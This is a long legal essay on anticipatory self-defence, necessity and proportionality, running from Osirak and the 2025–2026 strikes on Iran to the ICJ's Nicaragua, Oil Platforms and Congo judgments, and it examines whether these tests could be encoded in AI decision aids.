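In its National Security Strategy of September 2002, the Bush administration proposed to "adapt the concept of imminent threat" to enemies who might strike without warning. Finucane points out that when the United States invaded Iraq six months later, it claimed authority under Security Council resolutions, on the grounds that Iraq had breached the terms of an earlier ceasefire. He adds that the American government has never adopted preventive self-defence as a legal theory, which fits its 2003 claim better than the wording of its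 2002 strategy. The 2002 doctrine therefore has no use of force attached to it, and an engineer who recorded the invasion as an application of it would be making a legal mistake.

The killing of Qasem Soleimani, by contrast, came with too many reasons. Soleimani commanded the foreign operations arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and an American drone killed him at Baghdad airport on 3 January 2020. In the preceding weeks, an Iran-aligned militia had killed an American contractor in a rocket attack and organised an attack on the US embassy in Baghdad. American officials first said that Soleimani had been planning imminent attacks. Five days after the strike, the US government wrote to the Security Council about an escalating series of attacks that had already taken place, according to the U.S. Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i.* (2025).

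Iraq protested that the strike had violated its sovereignty. Agnès Callamard, then the UN's independent expert on extrajudicial killings, found that the United States had provided no evidence of an imminent attack. The intelligence about the plans remains secret, so an outsider adding this case to a dataset could not record how soon the attack would have come or how likely it was. Even the column for the US government's legal reason would need two entries that point to different rules, one allowing force to prevent a future attack and the other allowing it to answer a series of past attacks and discourage the next.

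### The attacks on Iran in June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. Within days, two Israeli legal scholars, Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, set out Israel's claims in *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War* (Just Security, 2025). According to press reports of Israeli intelligence, Iran was using its talks with the United States as cover while it made final preparations to test the assembly of a nuclear weapon. Israel's ambassador to the UN also claimed to have indications that Iran planned to attack on several fronts in the near future. The claim about the bomb fits the last-window test, and the ambassador's claim, if true, might satisfy the temporal test. Marko Milanovic, an international lawyer, objected that Israel had produced no evidence of an imminent attack.

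The timing also depended a good deal on Israel's own opportunities. Shany and Cohen note that an Israeli attack in October 2024 had badly weakened Iran's air defences, that Hezbollah, Iran's main ally in Lebanon, could no longer retaliate in strength, and that President Trump's 60-day deadline for a nuclear deal had passed. If a program calculated the last window of opportunity from such facts, any repair to Iran's air defences would count as the window starting to close, and the defender could create its own deadline by bombing those defences first.

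On 22 June American aircraft joined the attack, striking nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. In its letter five days later, the U.S. Mission to the United Nations relied on the collective self-defence of Israel and asked the Council to consider the nuclear threat in light of more than four decades of Iranian attacks. The letter does not use the word "imminent". It describes Israel's attack as "the latest stage of this international armed conflict", a phrase that later became the basis of the American case.

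Among other governments, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates condemned Israel's attack, while France and Germany reaffirmed its right to defend itself. Every state has that right, so reaffirming it does not establish that Israel acted within it.

### The attack of 28 February 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the opening strikes killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. The public evidence of an imminent attack was weaker than it had been in June. Trump had declared the nuclear sites "obliterated", and Secretary of State Marco Rubio had said shortly before the war that Iran was not enriching uranium. Omani mediators expected technical talks to continue the following week. But the American government said that Iran had massively expanded its production of ballistic missiles to shield a revived nuclear programme, and Israel's prime minister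 said that Iran was rebuilding at sites beyond the reach of bombs.

American officials gave several reasons in the first days. Trump said that Iran was "going to attack first". Rubio said on 2 March that Israel had been about to attack anyway and Iran would then have retaliated against American forces, so the United States struck first. He later withdrew this explanation. In *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force*, D’Alessandra (2026) quotes the legal scholar Eliav Lieblich, who argues in reply that a state cannot claim to pre-empt the response to an attack it is helping to carry out. Lieblich says the state must first withdraw from the plan and use any influence it has to stop its ally.

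Rubio's explanation shows a gap in the temporal test. Once Israel's attack was certain, Iran's retaliation was close, so a program that checked only timing would have approved the American strike. The program would need a further condition to exclude threats that the defender helped bring about.

The United States gave its formal justification ten days into the war. In the U.S. Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), Ambassador Mike Waltz wrote that any analysis of imminence must account for Iran's "decades of consistently malign foreign and domestic conduct". He listed the 1979 seizure of the American embassy in Tehran, the bombings of American barracks in Lebanon and Saudi Arabia, roadside bombs in Iraq and Iran's support for Hamas. He also wrote that the United States had exhausted peaceful measures.

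Past conduct is reasonable to consider. Bethlehem's list includes it as a pattern of continuing armed activity, and a state that has often attacked may well be more likely to attack again. But past conduct gives little indication of timing. Iran's hostility since 1979 was as much a fact in 2016 as in 2026, and an input that has nearly the same value every year cannot help a model identify the year in which an attack is close. It can only raise the predicted likelihood of an attack in every year. Finucane makes a similar legal point, denying that the United States has had a continuous right to use force against Iran for 47 years. He notes that the United States did not rely on the events of 1979 even when it fought Iran at sea in 1987 and 1988.

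The director of the National Counterterrorism Center resigned on 17 March, writing that Iran "posed no imminent threat to our nation".

### The theory of an ongoing conflict

On 21 April Reed Rubinstein, the State Department's Legal Adviser, published a fuller defence, the U.S. State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). It states that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence". The argument has five steps:

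1. Iran has attacked the United States and Israel for decades, directly and through armed groups that it supports. Between 2021 and 2024 Iran and these groups attacked Americans in Iraq and Syria more than a hundred times, and in 2024 Iran twice fired missiles and drones at Israel.
2. These attacks started an international armed conflict, which existed by June 2025 at the latest.
3. Such a conflict ends only with a general close of military operations, when one can reasonably rule out that fighting will resume. Rubinstein takes this test from the International Committee of the Red Cross.
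4. The ceasefire of June 2025 was only a pause. The parties made no agreement to end hostilities, continued to plan for more fighting, and failed to settle their dispute by negotiation.
5. In an ongoing conflict, a state need not show again that an attack is imminent, or reassess whether force is necessary and proportionate.

For the last step Rubinstein relies on a speech that Brian Egan, one of his predecessors, gave in 2016 about the campaign against the Islamic State group. Egan's statement is precise enough to write as a rule:

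> A state need not reassess imminence before each action if (i) it first resorted to force lawfully, after an actual or imminent armed attack, (ii) it is acting against the same armed group, and (iii) hostilities have not ended.

Rubinstein applies this rule to a state instead of an armed group, and extends it from imminence to necessity and proportionality. He also argues in the alternative that the war would satisfy those two requirements anyway. A footnote adds a last-window argument, that the last effective chance to prevent a nuclear attack would come before Iran had a weapon and the means to deliver it. Elsewhere he cites Bethlehem and lists several of Bethlehem's factors. Anyone labelling the case would have to decide which of these arguments the government relied on.

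Finucane's reply in Just Security, *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* (2026), first disputes the facts. Rubinstein wrote that no party had declared an end to hostilities, but Trump had announced the "Official END" of the war in June 2025, and in October the State Department had listed it among the wars he had ended. Rubinstein also does not identify any Iranian attack on Israel or the United States between that war and the next.

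Finucane's main objection is that the theory confuses the law of armed conflict with the law on resorting to force. The Red Cross test is used to decide when the humanitarian rules apply, and its threshold is deliberately low for that purpose, so even the capture of one soldier may be enough. Meeting that threshold does not establish who had the right to fight. Russia and Ukraine had been in an armed conflict since 2014, but nobody would accept that as a justification for the invasion of 2022. Rubinstein anticipates the objection and replies that a conflict that has not ended must be ongoing. That is true, but it leaves open whether the United States was entitled to use force in it.

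The date the conflict began therefore matters, because condition (i) of Egan's rule depends on who attacked first. Finucane complains that Rubinstein gives only the latest possible dates for its start. Iran's missile attacks of 2024 followed an Israeli strike on an Iranian government building in Damascus and the killing of a Hamas leader in Tehran, so who attacked first is open to argument. *Evaluating Israel’s Strikes in Iran* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025), which defends Israel's earlier strikes on similar grounds, dates the conflict from April 2024 or, arguably, from the revolution of 1979.

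Finucane also objects that Egan spoke only about imminence. In a legal framework published the same year, the American government said that necessity and proportionality still limit force in an ongoing conflict when that force could affect the rights of other states. Rubinstein has more support here than Finucane allows. Dinstein held that both conditions govern only the initial decision to fight. Shany and Cohen think that states generally behave as if he were right, although they side with the majority of recent scholars, who would apply the conditions throughout a conflict.

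Shany and Cohen accepted the theory for Israel's attack in June 2025, so their doubts about it in 2026 are useful evidence. In Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026), they point to the ceasefires agreed since the 2025 attack and the damage already done to the nuclear programme, and they find the separate American claim even weaker. They also report that Schmitt, who had thought the earlier attack legally arguable, saw no similar justification for a new one.

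A program would implement the theory as a switch placed before the imminence test. A single clash could turn it on, and it would stay on until somebody could rule out further fighting, which may take decades between lasting enemies. North and South Korea signed an armistice in 1953 but no peace treaty, and software built on a broad version of the theory might never require either of them to show that an attack was imminent. Ruling out further fighting also requires predicting what the enemy will do, which is the problem the switch seems to avoid.

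### How other governments responded

Shany and Cohen collected the reactions to the February attack. Canada and Australia supported it within hours. China and Russia condemned it, Spain and Italy denied that it was legal, and the African Union condemned both the attack and Iran's retaliation. Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and New Zealand expressed sympathy with its aims but declined to judge whether it was lawful. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, said this was "not the time to lecture our partners and allies".

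These statements make poor labels for a dataset. Belgium's foreign minister said that the operation did not comply with international law but was justified for global security, so a dataset that recorded only whether he approved would misrepresent his position either way. Shany and Cohen warn that a diplomatic position does not necessarily reflect a considered view of the law, and note that some states that condemned this attack had not condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

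Governments' actions may be better evidence. D'Alessandra reports that many American allies refused to let the United States launch attacks from their territory, and others agreed only to defensive operations. A government that fears legal liability for helping an aggressor has a reason to think carefully before lending an airfield. But a refusal may reflect fear of Iranian missiles more than a view of the law.

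In March the Security Council condemned Iran's attacks on neighbouring Gulf states, in a resolution that 136 countries co-sponsored, according to Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Qatar Sends Ninth Identical Letter to UN, UNSC Regarding Iranian Aggression* (2026). The Council has not condemned the United States' own attack, but little can be inferred from that, because the United States can veto any resolution against itself.

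By the summer the United States had shifted from citing decades of hostility to citing particular incidents. On 25 June a drone struck a cargo ship in the Strait of Hormuz, and the next day American forces hit military sites on Iran's coast. In the Security Council debate that followed, Iran called its own strikes defensive and Russia supported Iran's right to self-defence (United Nations, *Implement Peace Deal Now, Speakers Urge, as Security Council Meets*, 2026). In July the United States again described its strikes as a response to attacks on shipping, and Britain let it use British bases for them. Iran called the British decision an act of aggression (Xinhua, *Tehran condemns London's decision to allow U.S. use of British bases*, 2026). Under Rubinstein's theory, the United States would not have needed these new legal justifications if the conflict had been ongoing since at least June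 2025.

In November Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, argued that future risks alone do not justify self-defence, according to EconoTimes' *Iran's Araghchi Challenges U.S. Legal Case for Feb. 28 Strikes* (2026). The United States took much the same position on Osirak in 1981.

### The cases against the tests

On the facts that are public, the three tests that allow anticipation give these results:

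| Case | Temporal test | Last-window test | Multi-factor test | Do the tests disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, 1967 | Arguable: troops close, intentions unclear | Arguable: commitment unproven | Probably met | Slightly, over proof of intent |
| Osirak, 1981 | Not met | Not met if the weapon must exist; arguable if near-term capability counts | Depends on the weights | Yes |
| US doctrine, 2002 | Incompatible with the time limit | Compatible only where commitment and a closing window are shown | Depends on the case | Yes |
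| Soleimani, 2020 | Met only if the secret intelligence was right | Also depends on whether killing him would stop the attacks | Stronger, because of recent attacks | Partly |
| Israel and the US, June 2025 | Not met on public evidence | Disputed | Disputed | Yes |
| Israel and the US, February 2026 | Not met on public evidence | Weak: programme already set back | Depends on the weight of past attacks | Yes |

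The tests diverge most over nuclear programmes, where a mistake in either direction could be catastrophic. State reactions do not resolve the disagreement. Israel argued that it was running out of time to act both when it bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981 and when it attacked Iran in June 2025. The Security Council unanimously condemned the 1981 strike, but governments were divided over the 2025 attack. The reaction may have changed because Iran had recently fired missiles at Israel, because international inspectors had just found Iran in breach of its obligations, or because Western governments' alliances had changed. Two cases are too few to show which of these mattered, and a model trained on them might learn any of the three.

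### Too few cases, and unreliable labels

*Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States* (Deeks, Lubell and Murray, 2018) notes that machine learning finds correlations, so it needs many past situations with known outcomes. It is well suited to detecting cyber attacks, which produce measurable patterns in network traffic. There is much less data on armed attacks, which, as Roscini also observed, have been few and unlike one another. Governments also bluff. Iraq massed troops near Kuwait in 1990 and invaded, then massed them there again in 1994 and withdrew. The paper suggests that states may need to wait until they have enough data before building algorithms to predict armed attacks.

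The record contains too few cases to determine a rule. Suppose a programmer reduces Bethlehem's five factors to yes-or-no questions. There are 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations of answers, and a rule must give a verdict on each, so there are 2³² possible rules, about 4.3 billion. The table contains six uses of force, if the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025 count separately. Even if all six had undisputed verdicts and each had a different combination of answers, they would leave 26 combinations open, and 2²⁶ rules, about 67 million, would fit the record.

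The programmer can narrow the choice by assuming that strengthening a factor never makes force less lawful. Only 7,581 of the 4.3 billion rules satisfy that assumption, which is a legal judgment and does not come from the data.

The verdicts are also disputed. Deeks and colleagues expect a state reluctant to use force to choose different training cases from one that reads the Charter permissively. Each state could then build a model that reproduced its own views, and cite the model's accuracy as evidence that those views were right.

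The reasons in the record are also unreliable because governments can write or revise them after using force. Rubinstein published his defence 52 days after the war began, and the American account of the Soleimani strike changed within a week. A model trained on such documents would learn how governments justify force they have already used, rather than how to judge whether to use it. Much of the intelligence that would correct the record is secret. A government could add its own files, but it would seldom have those of its enemies, and other states could not check the result.

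The record also leaves out most decisions not to strike. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities and decided against it. China tested a bomb in October 1964 and has never used one in war. Cases like this are the best evidence of false positives, in which a feared attack never came, but they often stay in the archives for decades, and lists of uses of force omit them.

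Language models can read the letters, resolutions and scholarly replies directly, which removes some of the difficulties that Deeks and colleagues described in 2018. But they cannot find agreement that states never reached. Even if a model has read the whole debate, its output may be biased towards whichever side published more.

### What the record rules out

Even a record too thin to show when force is lawful can show some situations in which it is not. Osirak is the clearest example. Suppose the programmer scores it "yes" for grave harm and for the lack of a better later opportunity, and "no" for immediacy, probability and a pattern of attacks. If adding a factor never makes force less lawful, the Council's verdict against the strike also applies to the weaker cases, which have only one of those two factors or none at all. The verdict therefore settles four of the 32 situations and eliminates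 about a quarter of the 7,581 rules, leaving 5,573.

In its 1981 statement, the United States set out the underlying principle that military capacity is not enough by itself. Finucane adds that the International Court of Justice, in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, declined to treat mere possession as an unlawful threat of force. Even Rubinstein does not claim otherwise, since his footnote concerns a "self-avowedly hostile actor". A decision aid could safely apply this principle as a veto. If the only evidence against a state is that it has or is building a weapon, the aid should report that the law does not permit force.

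The invasion of Ukraine supports another negative rule, that an existing conflict is not enough to make a new attack lawful. In March 2022, 141 states voted in the UN General Assembly to deplore Russia's aggression, although the two countries had been fighting for eight years. Rubinstein could accept this rule and answer that Russia had no right to use force in the first place, whereas the United States did. The program would then have to establish who attacked first, which his theory leaves least clear.

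These vetoes would catch fewer cases than one might hope, because governments rarely justify force by an adversary's capability alone. In 2026 the United States also cited threats, past attacks and failed negotiations, so the veto based on Osirak would not have applied. A well-designed program would have referred the case to a lawyer and attached the American statement of 1981.

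## Necessity and proportionality: what the International Court of Justice has decided and what could be computed

Judgments of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) are a better source of verdicts than governments' reactions, and they also give the judges' reasons and the facts they accepted. But the Court has set out most of its law on necessity and proportionality in only three judgments and one advisory opinion. The judges' reasoning is more useful than their verdicts, because the claim of self-defence failed in all three judgments and a model trained on them could get every case right by always answering "unlawful".

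### Nicaragua: what triggers the right, and when a response comes too late

In the early 1980s the United States armed and trained the contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua, and took part in mining Nicaraguan ports. It argued that it was defending El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica, mainly because Nicaragua was sending weapons to rebels in El Salvador. In *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), the ICJ rejected the argument.

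In paragraph 195, the Court held that a state can commit an armed attack by sending armed bands across a border, if the "scale and effects" of the operation would have made it more than a frontier incident had regular troops carried it out. Supplying rebels with weapons does not qualify, so the Court needed no numerical threshold to hold, in paragraph 230, that the flow of arms to El Salvador would not have been an armed attack even at its peak. A program could apply that exclusion without much trouble. For a border raid, however, it would have to decide where a frontier incident ends, and the Court gave no minimum number of troops or deaths.

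When one state defends another, the victim must also declare that it has suffered an armed attack and ask for help. These two conditions are close to being rules. El Salvador did neither in public until August 1984, more than two years after the American operations began. A program could check those dates as well as a person could. The Court also noted that the United States had never reported its actions to the Security Council, which suggested that the government was not convinced it was acting in self-defence.

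In paragraph 237, the Court found that the United States did not need to intervene to remove the main danger to El Salvador, because that danger had already passed. El Salvador had completely repulsed the rebels' main offensive in January 1981, and the United States acted in December, or in March at the earliest. The Court did not need to settle which date was right, since both came after the danger had passed. A program with a fixed deadline, such as 60 days, would not capture this reasoning. Roscini lists acceptable reasons for responding late, including difficulty in identifying the attacker, the distance to the area and attempts to negotiate.

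The same paragraph contains an argument about proportionality that software could copy. The Court held that mining ports and attacking oil installations could not have been proportionate to Nicaragua's aid to the rebels, "whatever uncertainty may exist" about the scale of that aid. Analysts don't need to know the exact scale of what provoked a response if they can put an upper limit on it and the response plainly exceeds that limit. This method works only when the response is much larger than the provocation.

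In paragraph 194, the Court expressed no view on whether a state may use force in anticipatory self-defence against an imminent attack, because both governments had argued about attacks that had already happened. A program that cited this judgment for or against anticipatory force would be misreporting it, so its possible outputs must include "undecided" as well as "lawful" and "unlawful".

### Nuclear weapons and the survival of a state

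The program would need that third output again for the Court's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. In paragraph 41, the Court confirmed that customary law makes self-defence subject to necessity and proportionality. As Roscini sets out, the Court also held that the Charter's rules on force apply to every weapon, that environmental harm counts in assessing both conditions, and that proportionate force in self-defence must still comply with the law of armed conflict.

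Paragraphs 96 and 97 are harder to turn into a rule. The Court could not say whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful or unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake. Roscini at one point reads this as permission, but the Court did not give permission. He is right that an AI system advising on such weapons would first have to assess whether the state's survival was in danger. The Court did not define survival, and a state can lose a province or its government and still exist.

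### Oil Platforms: proof, target and scale

During their war in the 1980s, Iran and Iraq both laid mines in the Persian Gulf, and the US Navy escorted Kuwaiti tankers that had switched to the American flag. On 16 October 1987 a missile hit one of these tankers, the *Sea Isle City*, and injured six of its crew. Three days later American warships warned the Iranians on an offshore oil platform to leave, then destroyed the platform almost completely and severely damaged a second. On 14 April 1988 a mine severely damaged an American warship, the *Samuel B. Roberts*, and injured ten sailors. Four days later the United States launched Operation Praying Mantis, attacking two more oil complexes and destroying two Iranian frigates and several other vessels and aircraft.

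Iran sued under a 1955 treaty of friendship. The ICJ (2003) found that neither attack on the platforms was lawful self-defence and gave several independent reasons.

The United States had to prove that Iran had fired the missile and laid the mine, and it did not prove either. The Court found the satellite images of the alleged launch sites too unclear. A Kuwaiti officer had seen a missile pass overhead, but he gave his statement ten years later, and its Arabic version left out the missile's direction. Moored mines found near the *Samuel B. Roberts* had serial numbers matching those of Iranian mines, evidence the Court called "highly suggestive, but not conclusive".

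Shipping organisations and defence journals had also blamed Iran. In paragraph 60 the Court repeated a warning from *Nicaragua* that many reports may come from one source, and then have no more value as evidence than that source. A system that scans public reports for signs of an attack is especially prone to this mistake, because it may count a hundred copies of one false story as a hundred confirmations. Software could trace the copies back to their origin if its designers included that step.

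The Court then assumed for the sake of argument that Iran was responsible for all the incidents before the first American attack. It held in paragraph 64 that even together they did not amount to an armed attack on the United States. A missile fired from more than 100 kilometres away could not have been aimed specifically at the tanker it hit, and nobody had shown that the mines were meant for American ships. Yet in paragraph 72 the Court accepted that mining a single warship might be enough. A program that only counted damaged ships would not reproduce this reasoning, which also depends on whose ships they were and whom the attacker meant to hit.

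On necessity, the United States asked for some discretion to judge what its security required. The Court answered in paragraph 73 that the requirement is "strict and objective", with no room for discretion. Two facts counted against the Americans. They had complained to Iran many times about mines and attacks on shipping, but never about military activity on the platforms, which suggested that they had not thought it necessary to attack them. They had also attacked the second platform in 1987 as a "target of opportunity" that was not in the original plan. Software could have found both facts before the attack, since they would have been in the American government's own files.

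Finally, in paragraph 77, the Court found the 1988 response disproportionate to the mining of one ship. Iran's case concerned only the platforms, but the Court refused to "close its eyes to the scale of the whole operation".

### Congo: airports far from the border

The ICJ's *Case Concerning Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005) involved a much larger use of force. Ugandan troops had entered eastern Congo with the Congolese government's consent to fight anti-Ugandan rebels near the border. Uganda claimed that in September 1998 Congo and Sudan were preparing to attack those troops. On 11 September, Uganda decided to send more forces and seize the airfields and river ports through which its enemies could reach the border. By July 1999 it held the airport at Gbadolite, in the far north of Congo.

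According to Roscini, the Court held in paragraph 147 that taking airports and towns many hundreds of kilometres from the border was neither a necessary nor a proportionate response to the cross-border raids that Uganda said it had suffered. Roscini adds that the rebels did not operate from those places.

A computer can measure the distance from an airport to a border, but the Court did not set a maximum distance. Roscini accepts that a victim of a full-scale invasion, such as Ukraine, may be entitled to strike far beyond the border area. By contrast, after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, Britain generally did not attack targets on the Argentine mainland. How far a state may go depends on where the attack comes from and what is needed to stop it. Uganda argued along these lines that distant airfields were gateways for enemy troops, but a program that measured only distance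 would not take that argument into account.

The dates are clearer evidence against Uganda. Uganda acknowledged that its forces had taken Kisangani on 1 September, ten days before the decision that it described as its act of self-defence. Software that builds a timeline from military records would flag the discrepancy, and a lawyer could then ask Uganda to explain it.

### The questions inside necessity

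Necessity depends on whether the victim had a reasonable alternative to force. In practice, deciding this requires answering four questions, and data can help with each to a different extent.

| Question | What a machine could establish from data | What remains a judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an alternative to force? | Which measures exist, and which the state has already tried | Whether a state could reasonably be expected to choose them |
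| Would it work? | How similar measures turned out before | How this opponent would react, and how good a chance is good enough |
| Is there time to try it? | How long sanctions, talks or deployments usually take | When the attack will come, and how much risk to accept by waiting |
| Has the Security Council taken effective measures? | Whether it has adopted a resolution, and what the resolution requires | Whether the measures actually protect the victim |

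Listing alternatives to force is the easiest of these tasks for a machine. One alternative is to demand that the attack stop. Roscini says a victim should generally do this before using force, unless it would clearly be futile, and he would build the step into any system allowed to act by itself.

Predicting whether an alternative would work is much harder. Roscini points out that some American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and suggests that a similar system could predict whether a state will attack again. This seems too hopeful, because courts see enough defendants to check such predictions, while armed attacks are too rare for that. A government that learns what its enemy's software predicts can also change its plans.

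Whether a state has time to try peaceful means is easiest to judge when an attack is under way. Roscini quotes the legal scholars Dapo Akande and Thomas Liefländer on an "almost irrebuttable presumption" that peaceful means will then be inadequate. A program could adopt this presumption as a default, but it would need an exception for an invader that has stopped fighting and holds territory, since negotiations might persuade it to leave. Before an attack begins, its imminence is evidence that peaceful alternatives have run out.

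Some scholars have suggested that if AI can predict attacks earlier than people can, the law should let states strike earlier. Roscini replies that a forecast, however sophisticated, is still only a probability, and that an early warning leaves more time for peaceful measures, which makes force harder to justify. The second reply is stronger because it would hold even if the forecast were perfect. If a model correctly predicts an attack eighteen months ahead, the government has eighteen months to prevent it by other means. Supporters of the last-window test would answer that the chance to use force effectively might disappear sooner, but they would have to prove that separately.

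According to Roscini, the Charter's drafting history confirms that Security Council measures suspend the right of self-defence only if they are adequate, whatever their form. Sanctions might be enough in one crisis, while in another a resolution demanding that an invader withdraw might have no effect. A program that switched the right off whenever the Council adopted a resolution would deny the invaded state its right to defend itself. Because the Council may act after the fighting has started, Roscini also wants a person to be able to interrupt any response that an AI system controls.

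### Two readings of proportionality

Lawyers read proportionality in two ways. A state compares its response with the attack on the quantitative reading, and with the aim of ending the attack on the purposive reading. The facts of *Oil Platforms* show that the quantitative comparison is harder to calculate than it sounds, and that the two readings can lead to different results.

A program comparing the 1987 American attack with the missile strike that prompted it would get different results depending on what it counted. The American response would be smaller in injuries, because the missile hurt six people and the Iranians had warning to leave the platforms, but larger in property damage, because two platforms were wrecked or badly damaged compared with one damaged tanker. Counting lost oil would require a further assumption, since Iraqi raids had already stopped production there and the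 two governments disagreed about whether repairs were nearly complete. The ICJ chose none of these measures and said only that the attack might have been proportionate if it had been a necessary response to an armed attack by Iran.

Most measures of proportionality would give the same answer as the Court for 1988. A mine had damaged one ship without killing anyone, and the United States responded by destroying two frigates, a number of other vessels and aircraft, and much of two oil complexes.

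Even here, a programmer must decide what to include in the comparison. The Court compared the whole American operation with a single mine. The United States had tried to include earlier Iranian attacks, but the Court was not persuaded that they justified the response. Roberto Ago, who reported to the UN's International Law Commission on state responsibility, thought that a state facing a succession of attacks could answer them all with one much larger action. A program that followed Ago would need a rule for deciding which attacks belong to the series, and proof of who carried out each one.

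Under the purposive reading, a response is judged against its aim, so the source of the missile matters. The United States said that Iran had fired it from the Fao peninsula, and destroying an oil platform would have left the launcher intact. The United States also said that the platforms tracked convoys and helped to coordinate minelaying. If that was true, destroying them might have made some other attacks harder, but the link to the missile was weak. The 1987 response could therefore fail the purposive test even if the damage it caused was proportionate to the damage it answered.

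The opposite result was possible in 1988. If the United States had proved that Iran was mining the shipping lanes and would continue, sinking the vessels that laid the mines might have been the least force that could end the attacks, even though the damage far exceeded that done to one American ship. The United States would have had to justify attacking the frigates and the oil complexes separately.

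Most scholars, including Roscini, prefer the purposive reading. He argues that strict comparison with the attack could deprive a state of its only effective defence, for example when it takes a large operation to stop a series of small raids. He finds support for it in the nuclear weapons opinion, and only "some support" for the quantitative reading in the Court's decisions. The judgments seem to favour the quantitative reading more than he allows. In paragraph 176 of *Nicaragua*, the Court said the rule permits only measures "proportional to the armed attack", and in all three cases it compared the response with what the other side had done.

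Roscini's way to combine the readings is to treat a large difference in damage as evidence that the response went beyond defence. A decision aid could apply this approach by calculating the difference and prompting the government to explain it, without issuing a verdict.

Under the purposive reading, somebody has to decide how much force is enough. If a missile site is firing at a city and each air raid on it has an independent 70% chance of destroying it, the chance that at least one of *n* raids succeeds is 1 − 0.3ⁿ. That gives 70% for one raid, 91% for two, 97% for three and 99% for four. A government satisfied with a 90% chance would order two raids, and one that insisted on 99% would order four. The calculation is easy, but the law does not specify which figure to use.

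The quantitative reading of proportionality is attractive mainly because an attack leaves damage to count. In anticipatory self-defence with no earlier attack, there is no damage yet, so the state has to forecast the attack's form and effects. Roscini says this forecast must rest on a reasonable expectation, not speculation. A program would therefore compare one estimate with another, and an exaggerated forecast of the attack would make almost any response look proportionate.

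### Whether "reasonable" and "excessive" resist coding

Roscini's doubts about coding concern both the vagueness of the word "reasonable" and the comparison that proportionality requires. He argues that the things to be compared are different in kind, such as the need to repel an attack and the harm done in repelling it, and that it is unclear whether an algorithm could compare them. He concedes that the problem would be smaller on the quantitative reading.

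Roscini draws on Taylor Kate Woodcock, who reached a similar conclusion about the separate proportionality rule that protects civilians in the law of armed conflict. In the passage he quotes, Woodcock calls systems that try to replicate the proportionality assessment "not fit for purpose", because it is contextual, qualitative and value-laden.

A model can sometimes apply a word that is difficult to define, as Posner and Saran's experiment with GPT-5 showed. Statistical models also estimate house prices fairly well, although nobody has fully defined a reasonable price.

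However, when a model estimates a house price, the sale shows how far off the estimate was. There are too few agreed verdicts on the use of force to tell whether a model is applying the word "excessive" well or only consistently.

Engineers could still run a limited test by changing the facts of decided cases. Asking a language model for the actual result of *Oil Platforms* would prove little, since the judgment is probably in its training data. Engineers could change the facts so that the mine sinks the ship and kills its crew, or so that the United States has protested about the platforms for months. They could also place the airports that Uganda seized within five kilometres of its border. Each change should make the claim of self-defence stronger, or at least no weaker, so a model would fail if it treated the claim as weaker. The test would not show how many deaths or kilometres should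 change the verdict.

Woodcock's point about context is a strong objection to a model trained on past strikes, because such a model classifies each new strike by its resemblance to earlier ones. It is a weaker objection to a language model that can read the whole file, but the file may be incomplete. In *Oil Platforms*, for example, one significant fact was that the United States had never complained about the platforms, and a model could find that only if it had the full diplomatic record.

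The assessment is qualitative for human judges too, since they have no common unit for frigates, oil and injured sailors. They can still decide very unequal cases, and a model might also be able to. In a close case, any answer implies a weighting of one kind of harm against another. A commander who has to choose at least knows there is a choice to make, whereas a model may apply a weighting learned from its training data that nobody approved.

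The objection about values is the hardest to answer with better technology. A model might predict very accurately what most officers would call excessive, but if most officers were wrong, its predictions would repeat their error. A favourable output from the model would also not count as a reason before a court. Roscini sees a conflict between opaque systems and a requirement that the ICJ has called strict and objective.

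### Where a machine would help most

The best case for machine help is that people are often bad at the predictions these judgments depend on, and that software is not swayed by a desire for revenge or a fear of contradicting a minister. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, observes that governments have long overestimated their chances of victory and underestimated the cost, including in wars of self-defence. Experts have also underestimated a defender's chances, as in 2022, when many expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly.

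According to Roscini, simulations can estimate a weapon's blast, the civilian casualties and the damage to infrastructure, while satellite images can show pollution or deforestation. AI-run war games can explore how an opponent might respond and reveal options that officials had overlooked. These estimates would not establish that a response was proportionate, but without them a government would be guessing about one side of the comparison.

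Software could also reduce the force a state uses. In the missile site example, a government that wanted to be 99% certain of destroying the site and could not see the results would have to send all four raids. If image analysis could reliably show after each raid whether the site still worked, the government could stop at the first success. It would have the same chance of destroying the site but would need only about 1.4 raids on average. This fits the law well, because necessity and proportionality continue to apply after the first strike.

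A system would also be suited to keeping a running total of the damage from a whole operation and warning the government when that total had grown much faster than the threat. The Court judged the 1988 attacks on the platforms together with the rest of Operation Praying Mantis, but the officers who plan one strike may know little about the others.

Renic doubts that such systems will improve decisions overall. He is discussing the ethical principle that a state should not fight a war without a reasonable prospect of success, which he thinks has no universal measure. In Vietnam, American officials relied on statistics that were often inaccurate or irrelevant, and treated the number of enemy dead as a sign of progress. A machine that counts well could encourage the same mistake.

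The law of self-defence permits force for fewer aims than politicians may have. Ago wrote that defensive force must aim at repelling the attack "and nothing else". Other scholars take repelling an attack to include expelling an invader and restoring the territory it seized. A decision aid could therefore forecast whether each option would end the attack, without considering whether it would weaken a rival or impress an ally.

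A list of alternatives can also be misused. A government that has already decided on war could have a model produce forty peaceful options and a plausible reason for rejecting each, then present the document as proof of necessity. But the tool could also make that claim harder to sustain. Roscini expects AI to increase the information that counts as reasonably available to a state, so opponents would have good grounds to ask why a government that had such a system did not use it, or ignored an option it listed.

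## Hostile intent: how militaries have already tried to write the rule

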